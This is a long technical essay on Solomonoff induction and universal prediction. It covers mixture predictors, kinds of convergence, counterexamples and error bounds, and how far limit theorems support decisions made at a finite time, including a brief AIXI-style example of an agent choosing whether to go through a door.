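# Acting on a universal predictor that is correct only in the limit

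## The predictor, the decision problem and the meaning of "asymptotically correct"

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It averages the forecasts of every computable explanation of the data, giving more weight to explanations that a short program can express. If some computable process generates the sequence, the averaged forecasts approach the true probabilities as the sequence grows, with probability 1. No computer can calculate the average exactly, but Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat it as a gold standard that practical methods can approximate.

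People mostly want forecasts to help them make decisions, and they have to decide with a finite amount of data, while the convergence concerns what happens as the data grow without end. How useful the convergence is to someone deciding today depends on what converges, how they turn a forecast into an action, and whether the action changes what happens next.

### Measures, mixtures and one update by hand

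The sequence consists of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as {0, 1} for coin tosses. A string is a finite run of symbols. A measure μ gives every string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and the probability of each string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. In the binary case, this means μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). Under a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 2^−n. The forecast probability that the symbol a follows the string x is μ(a | x) = μ(xa)/μ(x).

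The symbols need not be independent or follow a stable pattern. A measure may put all its probability on a single sequence, making the process deterministic. Since a measure fixes every forecast after every history, Rathmanner and Hutter use "model", "hypothesis" and "environment" interchangeably. Most of the theory began with binary sequences. Larger alphabets needed separate proofs, because a forecaster who codes each symbol as a block of bits must predict the whole block before seeing any of it. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the main results to every finite alphabet.

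The true distribution μ is unknown. The forecaster therefore draws up a countable class of candidate models, gives each model ν a positive weight w_ν so that the weights sum to at most 1, and takes the average:

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

This is the mixture predictor. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, which gives ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x) for every string x and every model ν in the class. Much of the theory relies on this property, which is called dominance. It means that each model ν in the class assigns the observed data at most 1/w_ν times the probability that the mixture assigns them.

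For example, take three models of a binary sequence. Model A gives each symbol a one-quarter chance of being a 1, model B gives it a one-half chance, and model C produces only 1s. Suppose the forecaster starts with weights of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12 on these models, and the first symbol is a 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave the observed symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

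| Model | Chance of a 1 | Prior weight | Product | Weight after one 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly 0s | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| B, fair coin | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| C, only 1s | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The products sum to 0.40, which was the mixture's forecast of a 1 before the symbol arrived, and dividing them by 0.40 makes the new weights sum to 1. The forecast for the second symbol is 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 1, or 0.55. If another 1 comes, the forecast rises to about 0.73. A 0 would instead multiply model C's weight by zero and remove the model for good. By dominance, the product of the successive forecasts along an unbroken run of 1s, 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.73 and so on, can never fall below C's prior weight of 0.12, so the forecasts must climb towards 1.

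### From a mixture to the universal predictor

How well a mixture predicts depends on the class of measures it includes, and Solomonoff's idea was to include everything computable. The obvious class is the set of all computable measures. A mixture over this class exists mathematically, but any program that tries to list its members either misses some or includes things that are not measures. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the difficulty to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it and, at each step, outputs a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Therefore, no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence.

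Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's proposal rigorous, used a larger class. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes its members as machines that read the history, toss fair coins and print the next symbol. Such a machine may run forever on some histories without printing anything. Its probabilities for 0 and 1 then sum to less than 1, and it defines a semimeasure ν, which satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) and assigns at most 1 to the empty string. The gap is the probability that no further symbol comes. Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a formal drawback of using a class that a program can list, and doubts that it can be read as something like the probability that the world ends.

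These semimeasures are lower semicomputable. We can approximate one by running the machine on more and more patterns of coin tosses, for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the patterns that have so far produced the given string. The estimate never decreases and converges to the true value, but we don't have a margin of error for it at any stage.

Each model's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can imitate every other. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Similarly, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for a model ν, and the weight of ν is 2^−K(ν). A model that takes 20 bits to describe starts with a weight of about one in a million, and one that takes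 100 bits starts with a weight near 10^−30. No admissible program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1.

The mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures with these weights is the universal predictor M. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) also presents an alternative construction, which sums 2^−length over all programs whose output begins with x and agrees with the mixture up to a constant factor. M dominates every member of its class and is itself a member, so in this respect Levin's enlargement avoids Putnam's obstacle, but the obstacle remains for the forecasts. A forecast M(a | x) is a ratio of two numbers that one can approximate only from below, so the estimated ratio may rise or fall at any stage, and the person computing it never learns how close it is to the true value.

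The convergence result also assumes that the true distribution lies in the class. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, calls this a very weak assumption because all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. Both can be right, since the assumption is far weaker than those of ordinary statistics but nobody can check it from the sequence alone.

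### Three uses of the same mathematics

After the first symbol in the small example, three forecasters with the same data and weights can make different predictions. The first reports the mixture's probability of a 1, which is 0.55. The second must name a symbol and chooses the one with the higher mixture probability, so it says "1". The third uses only the model with the highest weight, which is A at 0.40. It therefore reports a probability of 0.25 for a 1, and would say "0" if it had to name a symbol.

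"Mode-selecting" can describe either of the last two forecasters, since a mode is the most probable item of a distribution. The most-probable-symbol predictor uses the mode of the forecast over symbols, while the single-model predictor uses the mode of the posterior over models. In the universal setting, a rule closely related to the single-model predictor forecasts with the shortest program that reproduces the data. Results about one of these rules do not apply to the others without further argument.

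Hutter notes that the most probable symbol is a discontinuous function of the forecast probabilities, so convergence of the forecasts does not prove that the predicted symbols converge. If the true chance of a 1 is exactly one half, forecasts that wander between 0.499 and 0.501 are excellent, but the predicted symbol may flip forever. The flipping does no harm in that case, because both guesses are equally good. Finding the larger of two probabilities may also require testing whether two real numbers are equal, and *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (2020) notes that such a test cannot always finish.

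The word "universal" also has more than one meaning. *Universal Densities Exist for Every Finite Reference Measure* (2022) calls a predictor universal if it minimises the long-run frequency of wrong guesses without prior knowledge of the source. This criterion measures the accuracy of guessed symbols, averaged over time, whereas the convergence of M concerns the predicted probabilities at each late step.

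### What "converges" means

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) distinguishes several types of convergence, two of which matter most for choosing actions.

Convergence with probability 1 means that the forecast error tends to zero along every sequence outside an exceptional set, which has probability zero under the true distribution. For each sequence outside that set and any error level above zero, there is a point after which the error stays below that level. That point may differ from sequence to sequence, and convergence with probability 1 gives no estimate of it. It also guarantees nothing about the sequences in the exceptional set. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) starts from this last limitation.

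Convergence in mean sum is a stronger condition. It requires the expected squared error, summed over all steps, to be a finite number c. Hutter shows that the expected number of steps with an error above ε is then at most c/ε², and that the probability that the number of such steps exceeds c/(ε²δ) is below δ. With c = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, the expected number of such steps is at most 200, and the probability of more than 20,000 is under one per cent.

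Convergence in mean sum implies convergence with probability 1, but the reverse fails, and a simple case shows why. Suppose that a forecast is completely wrong up to some random time T and exact afterwards, and that the chance of T being at least n is 1/n. T is finite with probability 1, so the forecasts converge with probability 1. The expected number of bad steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. A person who relied on convergence with probability 1 alone would have no finite expectation of how often the forecast will mislead. (It would be weaker still if only the expected squared error at time t tended to zero. Then a large error becomes improbable at any given late step, yet large errors may keep recurring along the same sequence.)

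Mixtures converge in mean sum, with c no larger than ln(1/w_μ). If model C is the truth in the small example, c is at most ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which allows for about 210 steps with an error above 0.1. Direct calculation gives four, so the bound holds but is very loose here. The bound also doesn't show when the bad steps occur. They may all come early, as in the example, or one may come after a million good ones. To rule out late errors, the decision maker would need a waiting time, fixed in advance, after which the error is guaranteed to stay below a stated level.

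Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives convergence both in difference and in ratio, and the distinction matters for rare disasters. The difference between the forecast and the true probability tends to zero for every symbol, while their ratio tends to 1 for the symbols that actually occur. If the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a million and the forecast is one in ten thousand, the difference is below 0.0001, but the forecast is a hundred times too high. If the catastrophe has not happened yet, convergence of the ratio along the observed symbols does not rule out this error.

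### When actions leave the sequence alone, and when they do not

In the passive setting, actions bring losses but do not influence later symbols. Hutter illustrates it with a person who chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. The weather does not depend on the choice. Losses run from 0 to 1:

| Loss | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the chance of rain is p, the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.2p and the sunglasses have an expected loss of p, so the umbrella is better when p exceeds one eighth. The three uses of the forecast give different results in this example. A decision maker with unequal losses needs the probabilities, because acting on the most probable symbol alone can lead to the worse choice. At a 30 per cent chance of rain, that symbol is "sunny", and someone who treats it as certain wears sunglasses at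 an expected loss of 0.30, when the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.16.

It also shows how much excess loss a small forecast error can cause. A person who acts on a forecast q instead of the true p chooses the wrong action only if q and p lie on opposite sides of one eighth. The excess loss is then 0.8 times the distance from p to one eighth, which is at most 0.8 times the forecast error. An error of 0.01 therefore causes an excess loss of at most 0.008. So in the passive setting, accurate forecasts lead to nearly optimal decisions at the same step, even when the chosen action keeps changing. But if the losses were a million times larger, the same error could cause an excess loss of up to 8,000, so a level of accuracy that is ample for the umbrella decision can be useless for decisions with higher stakes.

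In the active setting, actions influence what the decision maker observes later. AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that plans with a universal mixture, belongs to this setting. The example of an agent in a room with one door shows how much this changes the problem. Staying in the room gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The door opens only from the inside, and behind it is either a garden, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or a cell, which gives 0 forever. The agent has two models, which differ only in what they predict is behind the door.

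Suppose the garden has a weight of 0.6. The expected reward for going through the door is then 0.6 per step, compared with 0.5 for not going through, so an agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture goes through. If the truth is the cell, the first observation behind the door refutes the garden model, and every later forecast is perfect. The squared forecast errors, counted for both possible observations, sum to 0.72 over the agent's whole life. But the agent loses 0.5 in reward at every step, so its total loss grows without limit, and because the cell is a trap, no later action can recover that loss.

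If the garden instead has a weight of 0.4, the agent stays put. Both models predict exactly what it then sees, so the weights never change. If the garden is real, the agent forgoes half a unit per step forever, again with perfect forecasts. In both versions, the forecasts converge along the history that actually occurs. But the decision depended on forecasts for a history that had not occurred, and convergence does not guarantee that those are correct.

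### The question at time t

At time t, a person has a history of t − 1 symbols, a forecast for the next one, and a table of the losses at stake. The person also knows from a theorem that, with probability 1, the forecast error tends to zero. What can the person conclude about acting on the forecast at time t?

Convergence in the limit alone implies nothing numerical about the forecast at time t. If the first million forecasts of any predictor for which the theorem holds were replaced with nonsense, the theorem would still hold, because a limit does not depend on any finite beginning. This problem applies to M too, because its formula leaves the choice of universal machine open. A different machine changes K by at most an additive constant, which is harmless in the limit but can be decisive before it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal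 Induction*, acknowledge that universal measures can be distributed arbitrarily on sequences of any prescribed finite length. Hutter holds that the constant is of reasonable size for natural machines. That is plausible and may well make the early forecasts usable in practice, but it is a further premise about the machine, which the person at time t has to defend separately.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that Solomonoff induction succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it. The scale is right, since a source with a ten-line program should become predictable sooner than one with a million-line program. But someone who does not know the generating program does not know its length either, and no algorithm computes the Kolmogorov complexity K.

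If the decision maker assumes that the prior weight of the truth is at least some figure, a bound on total error limits their extra loss over the whole future, relative to the loss of the best informed decision maker. That may be enough for a long run of small decisions in the passive setting, but it may help little with a single large decision, because much of the error could still fall on that day. Counterexamples show which stronger guarantees are impossible to prove. One computable source on which a predictor keeps failing refutes a general claim, although it doesn't show how common such sources are. Tests have to use computable approximations, because M itself cannot be computed. They measure error rates at finite times, but only for the approximation and data that the experimenters chose.

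## Limit theorems and counterexamples: what convergence with probability 1 leaves open

Solomonoff proved the central convergence theorem in 1978. If a computable measure μ generates a binary sequence, the forecasts of the universal predictor M converge to those of μ with μ-probability 1. Hutter extended the result to every finite alphabet in 2001. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) states it for any semimeasure that dominates the whole class, so the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine.

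The usual proof limits the number of bad steps by adding up the relative entropy between the two forecasts. Hutter and Muchnik sharpen that limit, measuring error by the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two forecasts' probabilities. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, the expected number of steps with a distance of at least 0.01 is at most about 1,382, and the chance that the number reaches 2,382 is below one per cent.

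### Forecasts of the whole future

The theorem concerns the next symbol, but many decisions depend on longer stretches, such as whether a component will ever fail or whether a run of losses will end. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about such forecasts in 1962. Let Q be the true measure and P the forecaster's, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with Q-probability 1, the largest gap between their conditional probabilities, over all events in the entire future, tends to zero.

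A mixture ξ meets the condition because its dominance over the true distribution μ extends from strings to events. For any event E, ξ(E) is at least w_μ times μ(E), so every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. The same holds for M if we count "the sequence stops" as a possible outcome.

Convergence on the next symbol does not guarantee agreement about the whole future. Suppose a source produces only 0s, and a forecaster gives a 1 at step t the probability 1/(t+1). The error on the next symbol tends to zero. But the forecaster's probability of seeing no 1 from step t to step T is t/(T+1), which also tends to zero as T grows, so at every step the forecaster still gives probability 1 to a 1 appearing eventually. Absolute continuity fails here because the forecaster gives probability zero to the sequence that actually occurs. *Merging and testing opinions*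 (2014) proves that, for forecasters who give every finite string a positive probability, agreement about the whole future requires absolute continuity.

So M's predictions eventually become accurate, even about the infinite future. But Blackwell and Dubins give no rate of convergence, and M can converge extremely slowly.

### Why nobody can fix a waiting time

No waiting time T guarantees that M's error stays below one half after T symbols for every computable source. M converges on the sequence that contains only 0s, so for some n larger than T, it gives a 1 a probability below one half after n zeros. Now take the computable source that prints n zeros and then 1s forever. M makes the same forecast after those n zeros, so its error on the next symbol is more than one half. The argument applies to every predictor that learns the all-zero sequence, so a better prior would not help.

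The probability that M assigns to a switch after n zeros depends on how hard n is to describe. A program for "n zeros, then 1s" can be made by adding n to a program for "0s forever", which takes about K(n) more bits. The weight of the switching source is therefore about 2^(−K(n)) times that of the all-zeros source. As Hutter and Muchnik note, M's probability of a 1 after n zeros is also about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. It is at least that large because the switching program contributes that much. It can't be much larger because the probabilities of switching at different times sum to at most 1 and can all be approximated from below, and any list of weights with these two properties lies below a constant times 2^(−K(n)).

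One way to encode a number so that a machine can tell where it ends is to write it in binary and put zeros in front, one fewer than it has digits. The number 20 is 10100 in binary and becomes 000010100, which has nine bits. A program that outputs 2^20, or 1,048,576, needs to contain only the exponent. A program for a typical number of similar size must contain the number of digits after the leading 1, which again takes nine bits, and then those 20 digits. Fewer than one in a thousand of these numbers can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the 20 digits, because there are too few programs that short.

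| Zeros seen so far | What the program must contain | Bits | Rough chance of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20, about a million | the exponent 20 | 9 | 1 in 512 |
| a typical number with 21 binary digits | its length and 20 digits | 29 | 1 in 537 million |
| 2^30, about a billion | the exponent 30 | 9 | 1 in 512 |
| a typical number with 31 binary digits | its length and 30 digits | 39 | 1 in 550 billion |

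These figures omit the constant factor, which depends on the universal machine and could outweigh the differences at this scale. As the numbers grow, the differences eventually exceed any constant.

M's probability of a switch therefore falls to almost nothing at typical values of n but rises again at simple ones, and it can be as high after a billion zeros as it was after a million. In this code, the chances sum to at most 1, so at most 512 values of n can have a chance of 1 in 512 or more, but those values may be arbitrarily large. The rises at simple values can be reasonable. A 32-bit counter, for example, overflows after 2^32 steps, and a forecaster whose probability of a switch fell steadily up to that point would have failed to allow for the overflow.

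The same estimate shows that M can be badly wrong about rare events. Hutter and Muchnik let the true chance of a 1 at step n be 1/(2n³), so the probability that no 1 ever occurs is about 0.45. If none occurs, M's forecast of a 1 at step n is at least of order 1/n², because K(n) is at most about twice the binary logarithm of n. M therefore overstates the risk by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n, even though the difference between its forecast and the true chance converges to zero, as the theorem implies.

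Assuming that the true source is simple does not give a computable bound on the waiting time. Suppose the source's complexity is at most k bits, and let B(k) be the largest number with complexity at most k. Sources that print N zeros and then 1s have complexity of about K(N), so B(k) is, up to a constant change in k, the latest time at which such a source can switch. B(k) grows faster than any computable function of k.

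For any computable function f, however fast it grows, B(k), the largest number with a complexity of at most k, is larger than f(k) once k is large enough. A program that computes f(k) + 1 needs the instructions for f, whose length is fixed, and a description of k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits. For large enough k, the total is below k, so f(k) + 1 has a complexity of at most k and B(k) must be larger than f(k). With f(k) = 2^(2^k) and k = 1,000, the description of k takes 19 bits, which leaves 981 bits for the instructions to compute a double exponential. Some source with a description of roughly 1,000 bits therefore prints more than 2^(2^1000) zeros before it switches.

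A waiting time that works for all sources of complexity at most k must extend past these switches, so no program can compute it from k. M's total error on the same sources is still modest. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, quote the standard result that on a computable sequence with a k-bit program, the probabilities M gives to not seeing the right symbol sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For k = 1,000, the bound is about 693 plus the constant.

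Someone who accepts M's weights as their own degrees of belief can reply that the late switches hardly matter, because a source that switches at B(k) has a weight of only about 2^(−k). This reply is coherent, but it relies on the prior being right about which sources are likely, which is a stronger assumption than the convergence theorem needs.

### "Never" and "not soon"

After a long run of 0s, the probability that a 1 will ever come is the sum of the chances of all later switches. This sum falls far more slowly than the chance of a 1 at a typical next step. If we count only the switches at powers of two, using the code above and leaving out the constant, the sum is about 5.3 per cent once the run has passed 2^20 zeros and about 2.7 per cent once it has passed 2^40, so a run about a million times longer only halves the probability.

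In general, as long as the run is shorter than B(k), at least one switch with a weight of about 2^(−k) still lies ahead, so the probability that a 1 will come can't fall much below that. Since B outgrows every computable function, confidence that a 1 will never come approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make this point in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* about the statement that all future rewards will be non-negative, and credit it to Michael Cohen and Hutter (2020). Blackwell and Dubins's result still holds, so M does converge in the limit.

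Confidence about the near future behaves much better. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a lemma for an agent that forecasts with a mixture ξ while it follows any policy whatever. Take an event that never happens in the true environment μ, such as a negative reward. At each time t, let α_t be the mixture's probability that the event happens s steps later, or that the sequence has stopped by then. The lemma bounds the expected total of these false alarms over the agent's whole life:

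E[Σ α_t] ≤ s ln(1/w_μ)

For s = 1, each time the mixture gives the event a probability α and the event does not happen, the mixture has put a fraction α of its probability on something false. Dominance limits how much probability it can misplace in this way, so the expected total is at most ln(1/w_μ). For s = 100, the forecasts made at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on cover stretches that do not overlap, so the same bound applies to their total. It also applies separately to the forecasts made at steps 1, 101, 201 and so on. There are 100 such series, which gives the factor s.

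Ebtekar and Cohen add that the lemma holds for any event that never occurs in the true environment. Choosing the event "a 1 has appeared within the last s steps" therefore extends the same bound to all of the next s steps.

With a prior weight of 2^(−20), ln(1/w_μ) is about 13.9. For a horizon of 100 steps, the false alarms total at most 1,386 in expectation, so the expected number of times the mixture assigns the event a probability above one per cent is at most about 139,000. For a horizon of a million steps, this last bound rises to about 1.4 billion. The bound becomes useless as the horizon grows, which is consistent with the slow convergence for "never". Someone who can revisit a decision every hundred steps therefore has a finite bound on the expected total of false alarms, but someone who must decide once, on the premise that a disaster will never come, does not.

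### Random sequences on which a universal predictor fails

The exceptional set in the convergence theorem might contain only bizarre sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever, or it might also contain sequences that look ordinary.

Per Martin-Löf gave the standard precise definition of an "ordinary" sequence. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every test of randomness that a program can carry out, such as having the right frequencies in the long run. Levin showed that this is equivalent to there being a constant c such that M never gives the first n symbols more than c times the probability that μ gives them. Roughly, no computable alternative to μ ever fits the data better than μ by more than a fixed factor. The sequences with this property have μ-probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik report an error in a published proof that M converges on all of these sequences,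 which appeared in a standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi.

They prove that convergence can fail. Their counterexample uses a fair coin and a sequence α that is in effect the first random sequence in dictionary order. At step n, α takes the symbol 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and otherwise takes 1. M's probability for the first n symbols never exceeds 2^(−n), the fair-coin value, so α is random by Levin's condition. No program can compute α, but a program can approach it through sequences that come earlier in dictionary order.

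Hutter and Muchnik then build a semimeasure ν that spreads fair-coin probability over the strings to the left of α and gives none to those on the right. Wherever α has a 0, the branch with a 1 lies on the right, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty, although its true probability is one half. A mixture of eight ninths ν and one ninth M still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is a universal predictor. Yet along α, it gives probabilities of at least two thirds to symbols whose true probability is one half at a non-vanishing fraction of all steps.

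The result has little practical effect, because a fair coin produces α with probability zero and the construction needs both a sequence tailored to M and a predictor tailored to that sequence. But it shows that the theorem is about sources and can't be applied to a particular sequence just because the sequence looks random. It also shows that two universal predictors can differ forever on the same random data, so the choice between them can matter beyond the early steps. Hutter and Muchnik prove the failure for some universal semimeasures but not for all.

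They also construct a predictor, W, that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable measure, over any finite alphabet. W is a mixture that leaves out most of the defective models. A program examines each semimeasure in the list and passes on its probabilities only for lengths at which the semimeasure has so far kept nearly all of its probability. This leaves genuine measures unchanged. A model that loses probability ends up assigning zero to all long strings, so it drops out of the mixture as the data grow.

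Unlike M, W is not universal, because it fails to dominate some lower semicomputable semimeasures. Its guarantee for total error is also weaker. If the true measure is at position one million in the list, M's bound is on the order of 14, the natural logarithm of a million, while W's is on the order of 700,000. Hutter and Muchnik also do not obtain a complete rate of convergence for W on individual sequences. A person at time t who replaced M with W would remove an exception of probability zero but have a much looser error bound.

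### Simple patterns in patternless data

All these results assume that some computable measure generates the whole sequence, but in many problems only part of the sequence has a pattern. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification is a case of sequence prediction in which examples alternate with their labels and only the labels have to be predicted. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate the difficulty with a program that sorts video files into black-and-white and colour films. The rule for the label is simple, but any realistic measure over films is very complex, so a bound that depends on the complexity of the whole source is weak.

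Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, reduce the problem to a simple case. The odd bits are arbitrary, and each even bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits. If coin tosses supply the odd bits, the whole sequence has a computable source and Solomonoff's theorem applies. If the odd bits come from no computable source, the theorem does not apply, and they prove that on some of these sequences M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

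These failures occur because M is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to less than 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov explain that on these sequences M repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to there being no further symbol, even when the next bit is already fixed. They expect such failures for certain universal semimeasures but not for all. The remedy is to normalise M by dividing its probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum. Lattimore and colleagues show that normalised M learns every pattern described by a computable rule that reads the history, either names the next bit or abstains, and is right whenever it names a bit. If the rule names infinitely many bits, normalised M's probability for the named bits tends to 1.

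The proof by Lattimore and colleagues uses the fact that any program that contradicts the rule can be cut off at its first contradiction, where it has printed a finite string and can halt. In the long run, programs that print a given string and halt have a negligible share of the weight of all programs that print it, whether or not they continue. The wrong bit therefore gets a negligible share of the weight. The result about halting programs was unpublished when Lattimore and colleagues used it, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of its proof in 2026.

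Normalising multiplies both symbols' probabilities by the same factor, so it never changes which symbol is more probable. A predictor that picks the most probable symbol therefore predicts the even bits correctly from some time on, with or without normalisation. Without normalisation, only the size of the probability is wrong. Someone who weighs unequal losses needs that size and should normalise. The choice makes no difference to most other results in the field, which is why Lattimore and colleagues call theirs unanticipated.

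The rule must always reach a decision, at least along the actual sequence. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever. They also asked whether it extends to rules that fix only the probability of the selected bits. Kusum proves such an extension for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the outputs of machines that can consult it. The proof does not settle the question for the ordinary predictor.

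The theorem had no rate for fifteen years, until Bauwens and Kuznetsov supplied one. If a k-bit program decides which strings fit the pattern, the squared errors of normalised M on the fixed bits sum to at most a constant times k⁴4^k. For a 20-bit pattern that is about 10^17 times the constant, which is too large to guarantee anything over a realistic amount of data. They do not know whether a bound that is polynomial in k holds. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, although slowly. It reaches at least the order of log N/(log log N)² within N symbols, for infinitely many N.

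M does better at classification. If a k-bit program computes the label within a computable time limit fixed beforehand, the squared errors on the labels sum to at most the order of k³ log⁴ k, however complex the examples are. For k = 20, that is a few million times a constant that depends on the time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, even for the simplest classifier, which labels every example 0. This happens because M predicts the examples as well as the labels. For a variant called online algorithmic probability, the sum of the unsquared errors stays below a constant.

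## Bounds on total error and total loss when actions do not affect the data

Dominance bounds the mixture's total expected error at every finite time, which convergence in the limit alone does not. The bound is a fixed number that holds over any number of symbols, including the whole infinite future, and it depends only on the prior weight of the true distribution. In the passive setting, it also limits wrong guesses and lost money.

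### Deriving the limit

The derivation measures error by relative entropy. If the true distribution gives the next symbol a the probability μ(a | x) and the mixture gives it ξ(a | x), the relative entropy at step t is

d_t = Σ_a μ(a | x) ln( μ(a | x) / ξ(a | x) )

It is zero when the two forecasts agree, and it grows without limit as the mixture's probability for a likely symbol approaches zero. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives the argument for every finite alphabet.

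By the chain rule, the probability of a whole string is the product of the successive forecasts. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so for any string of n symbols,

ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ) = Σ_t ln( μ(x_t | earlier symbols) / ξ(x_t | earlier symbols) )

Taking the expectation under μ turns the right-hand side into D_n, the total expected relative entropy of the first n forecasts. By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) for every string x, so the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) on the left-hand side never exceeds 1/w_μ, and therefore D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

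It remains to connect relative entropy with squared error. Let s_t be the squared difference between the two forecasts, summed over all symbols. For two symbols, with true probability y and forecast z for one of them, a standard inequality states that 2(y − z)² is at most the relative entropy. A larger alphabet reduces to this case if we put the symbols that the mixture overrates into one group and the rest into another. Grouping can only lower the relative entropy, and the squared error between the groups is at least as large as the squared error between the individual symbols. So s_t ≤ d_t at every step, and if S_n is the total expected squared error,

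S_n ≤ D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ)

We write b for the number on the right. With the universal weights, b is K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit in the description of the true distribution. In the example with three models, b is about 2.12 if the source produces only 1s. The first three forecasts have relative entropies of 0.92, 0.60 and 0.32, so the relative entropies of all later forecasts add up to at most 0.29.

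In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter uses the normalised forecasts of the universal predictor M. Normalising only raises the probability of each string, so dominance still holds.

### How many forecasts can be far off

The counts for convergence in mean sum now apply with b as the bound on the total. The expected number of steps with an error above ε is at most b/ε², because each such step adds more than ε² to the total. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean, so a single run has at most b/(ε²δ) such steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

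Take a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, so that b is about 69.3. The expected number of forecasts with an error above 0.1 is at most about 6,930, and with 99 per cent confidence the actual number is at most about 693,000. In a binary sequence, the probabilities of a 1 and a 0 are off by the same amount, so s_t includes that error twice. The expected number of steps on which the probability of a 1 is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 3,466.

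The figure of 693,000 is larger than necessary because it comes from Markov's inequality. Hutter and Muchnik proved a sharper bound on the Hellinger distance. The squared error is at most twice that distance, so their bound reduces the figure to about 16,000 at the same confidence.

The true distribution doesn't have to be in the class. Hutter shows that if some model in the class stays within a total relative entropy c of the truth, the bound becomes that model's ln(1/w) plus c. This helps when the model's errors die out, but if the model stays slightly wrong forever, c keeps growing. For example, if a coin is fair and the nearest model in the class gives heads a 51 per cent chance, c grows by about 200 over a million tosses, roughly three times the 69.3 for a 100-bit source.

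### Wrong guesses

The predictor that always picks the most probable symbol may never settle on one, for example when the data are fair coin flips and its forecasts wander around one half. It can also settle on the wrong symbol. Hutter considers two models in which the chance of a 1 at step t is ½ + g_t and ½ − g_t, where g_t shrinks roughly like 1/(√t ln t). The squares of these gaps have a finite sum, so even an infinite sequence contains too little evidence to rule out the false model. If the false model keeps more than half of the weight, the mixture picks the less probable symbol at every late step, although its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Each wrong choice raises the chance of an error only slightly, but the gaps have an infinite sum, so the number of extra errors grows without limit.

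A finite total squared error is not enough to bound the number of wrong guesses. In Hutter's example, a predictor that knows μ errs with probability 1/n² at step n, and the mixture errs with probability 1/n. The squared differences between these probabilities have a finite sum, but the expected number of errors is finite for the predictor that knows μ and infinite for the mixture. Ruling out this case takes a separate argument.

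Suppose that at step t an informed predictor, which uses μ, picks one symbol, and the mixture picks another whose probability under μ is lower by g. The mixture must assign its own choice at least as high a probability as the informed predictor's choice. The smallest change from μ that allows this moves both probabilities to their midpoint, a shift of g/2 each, so the squared error s_t is at least g²/2. The mixture's extra chance of a wrong guess is g, which is therefore at most √(2s_t).

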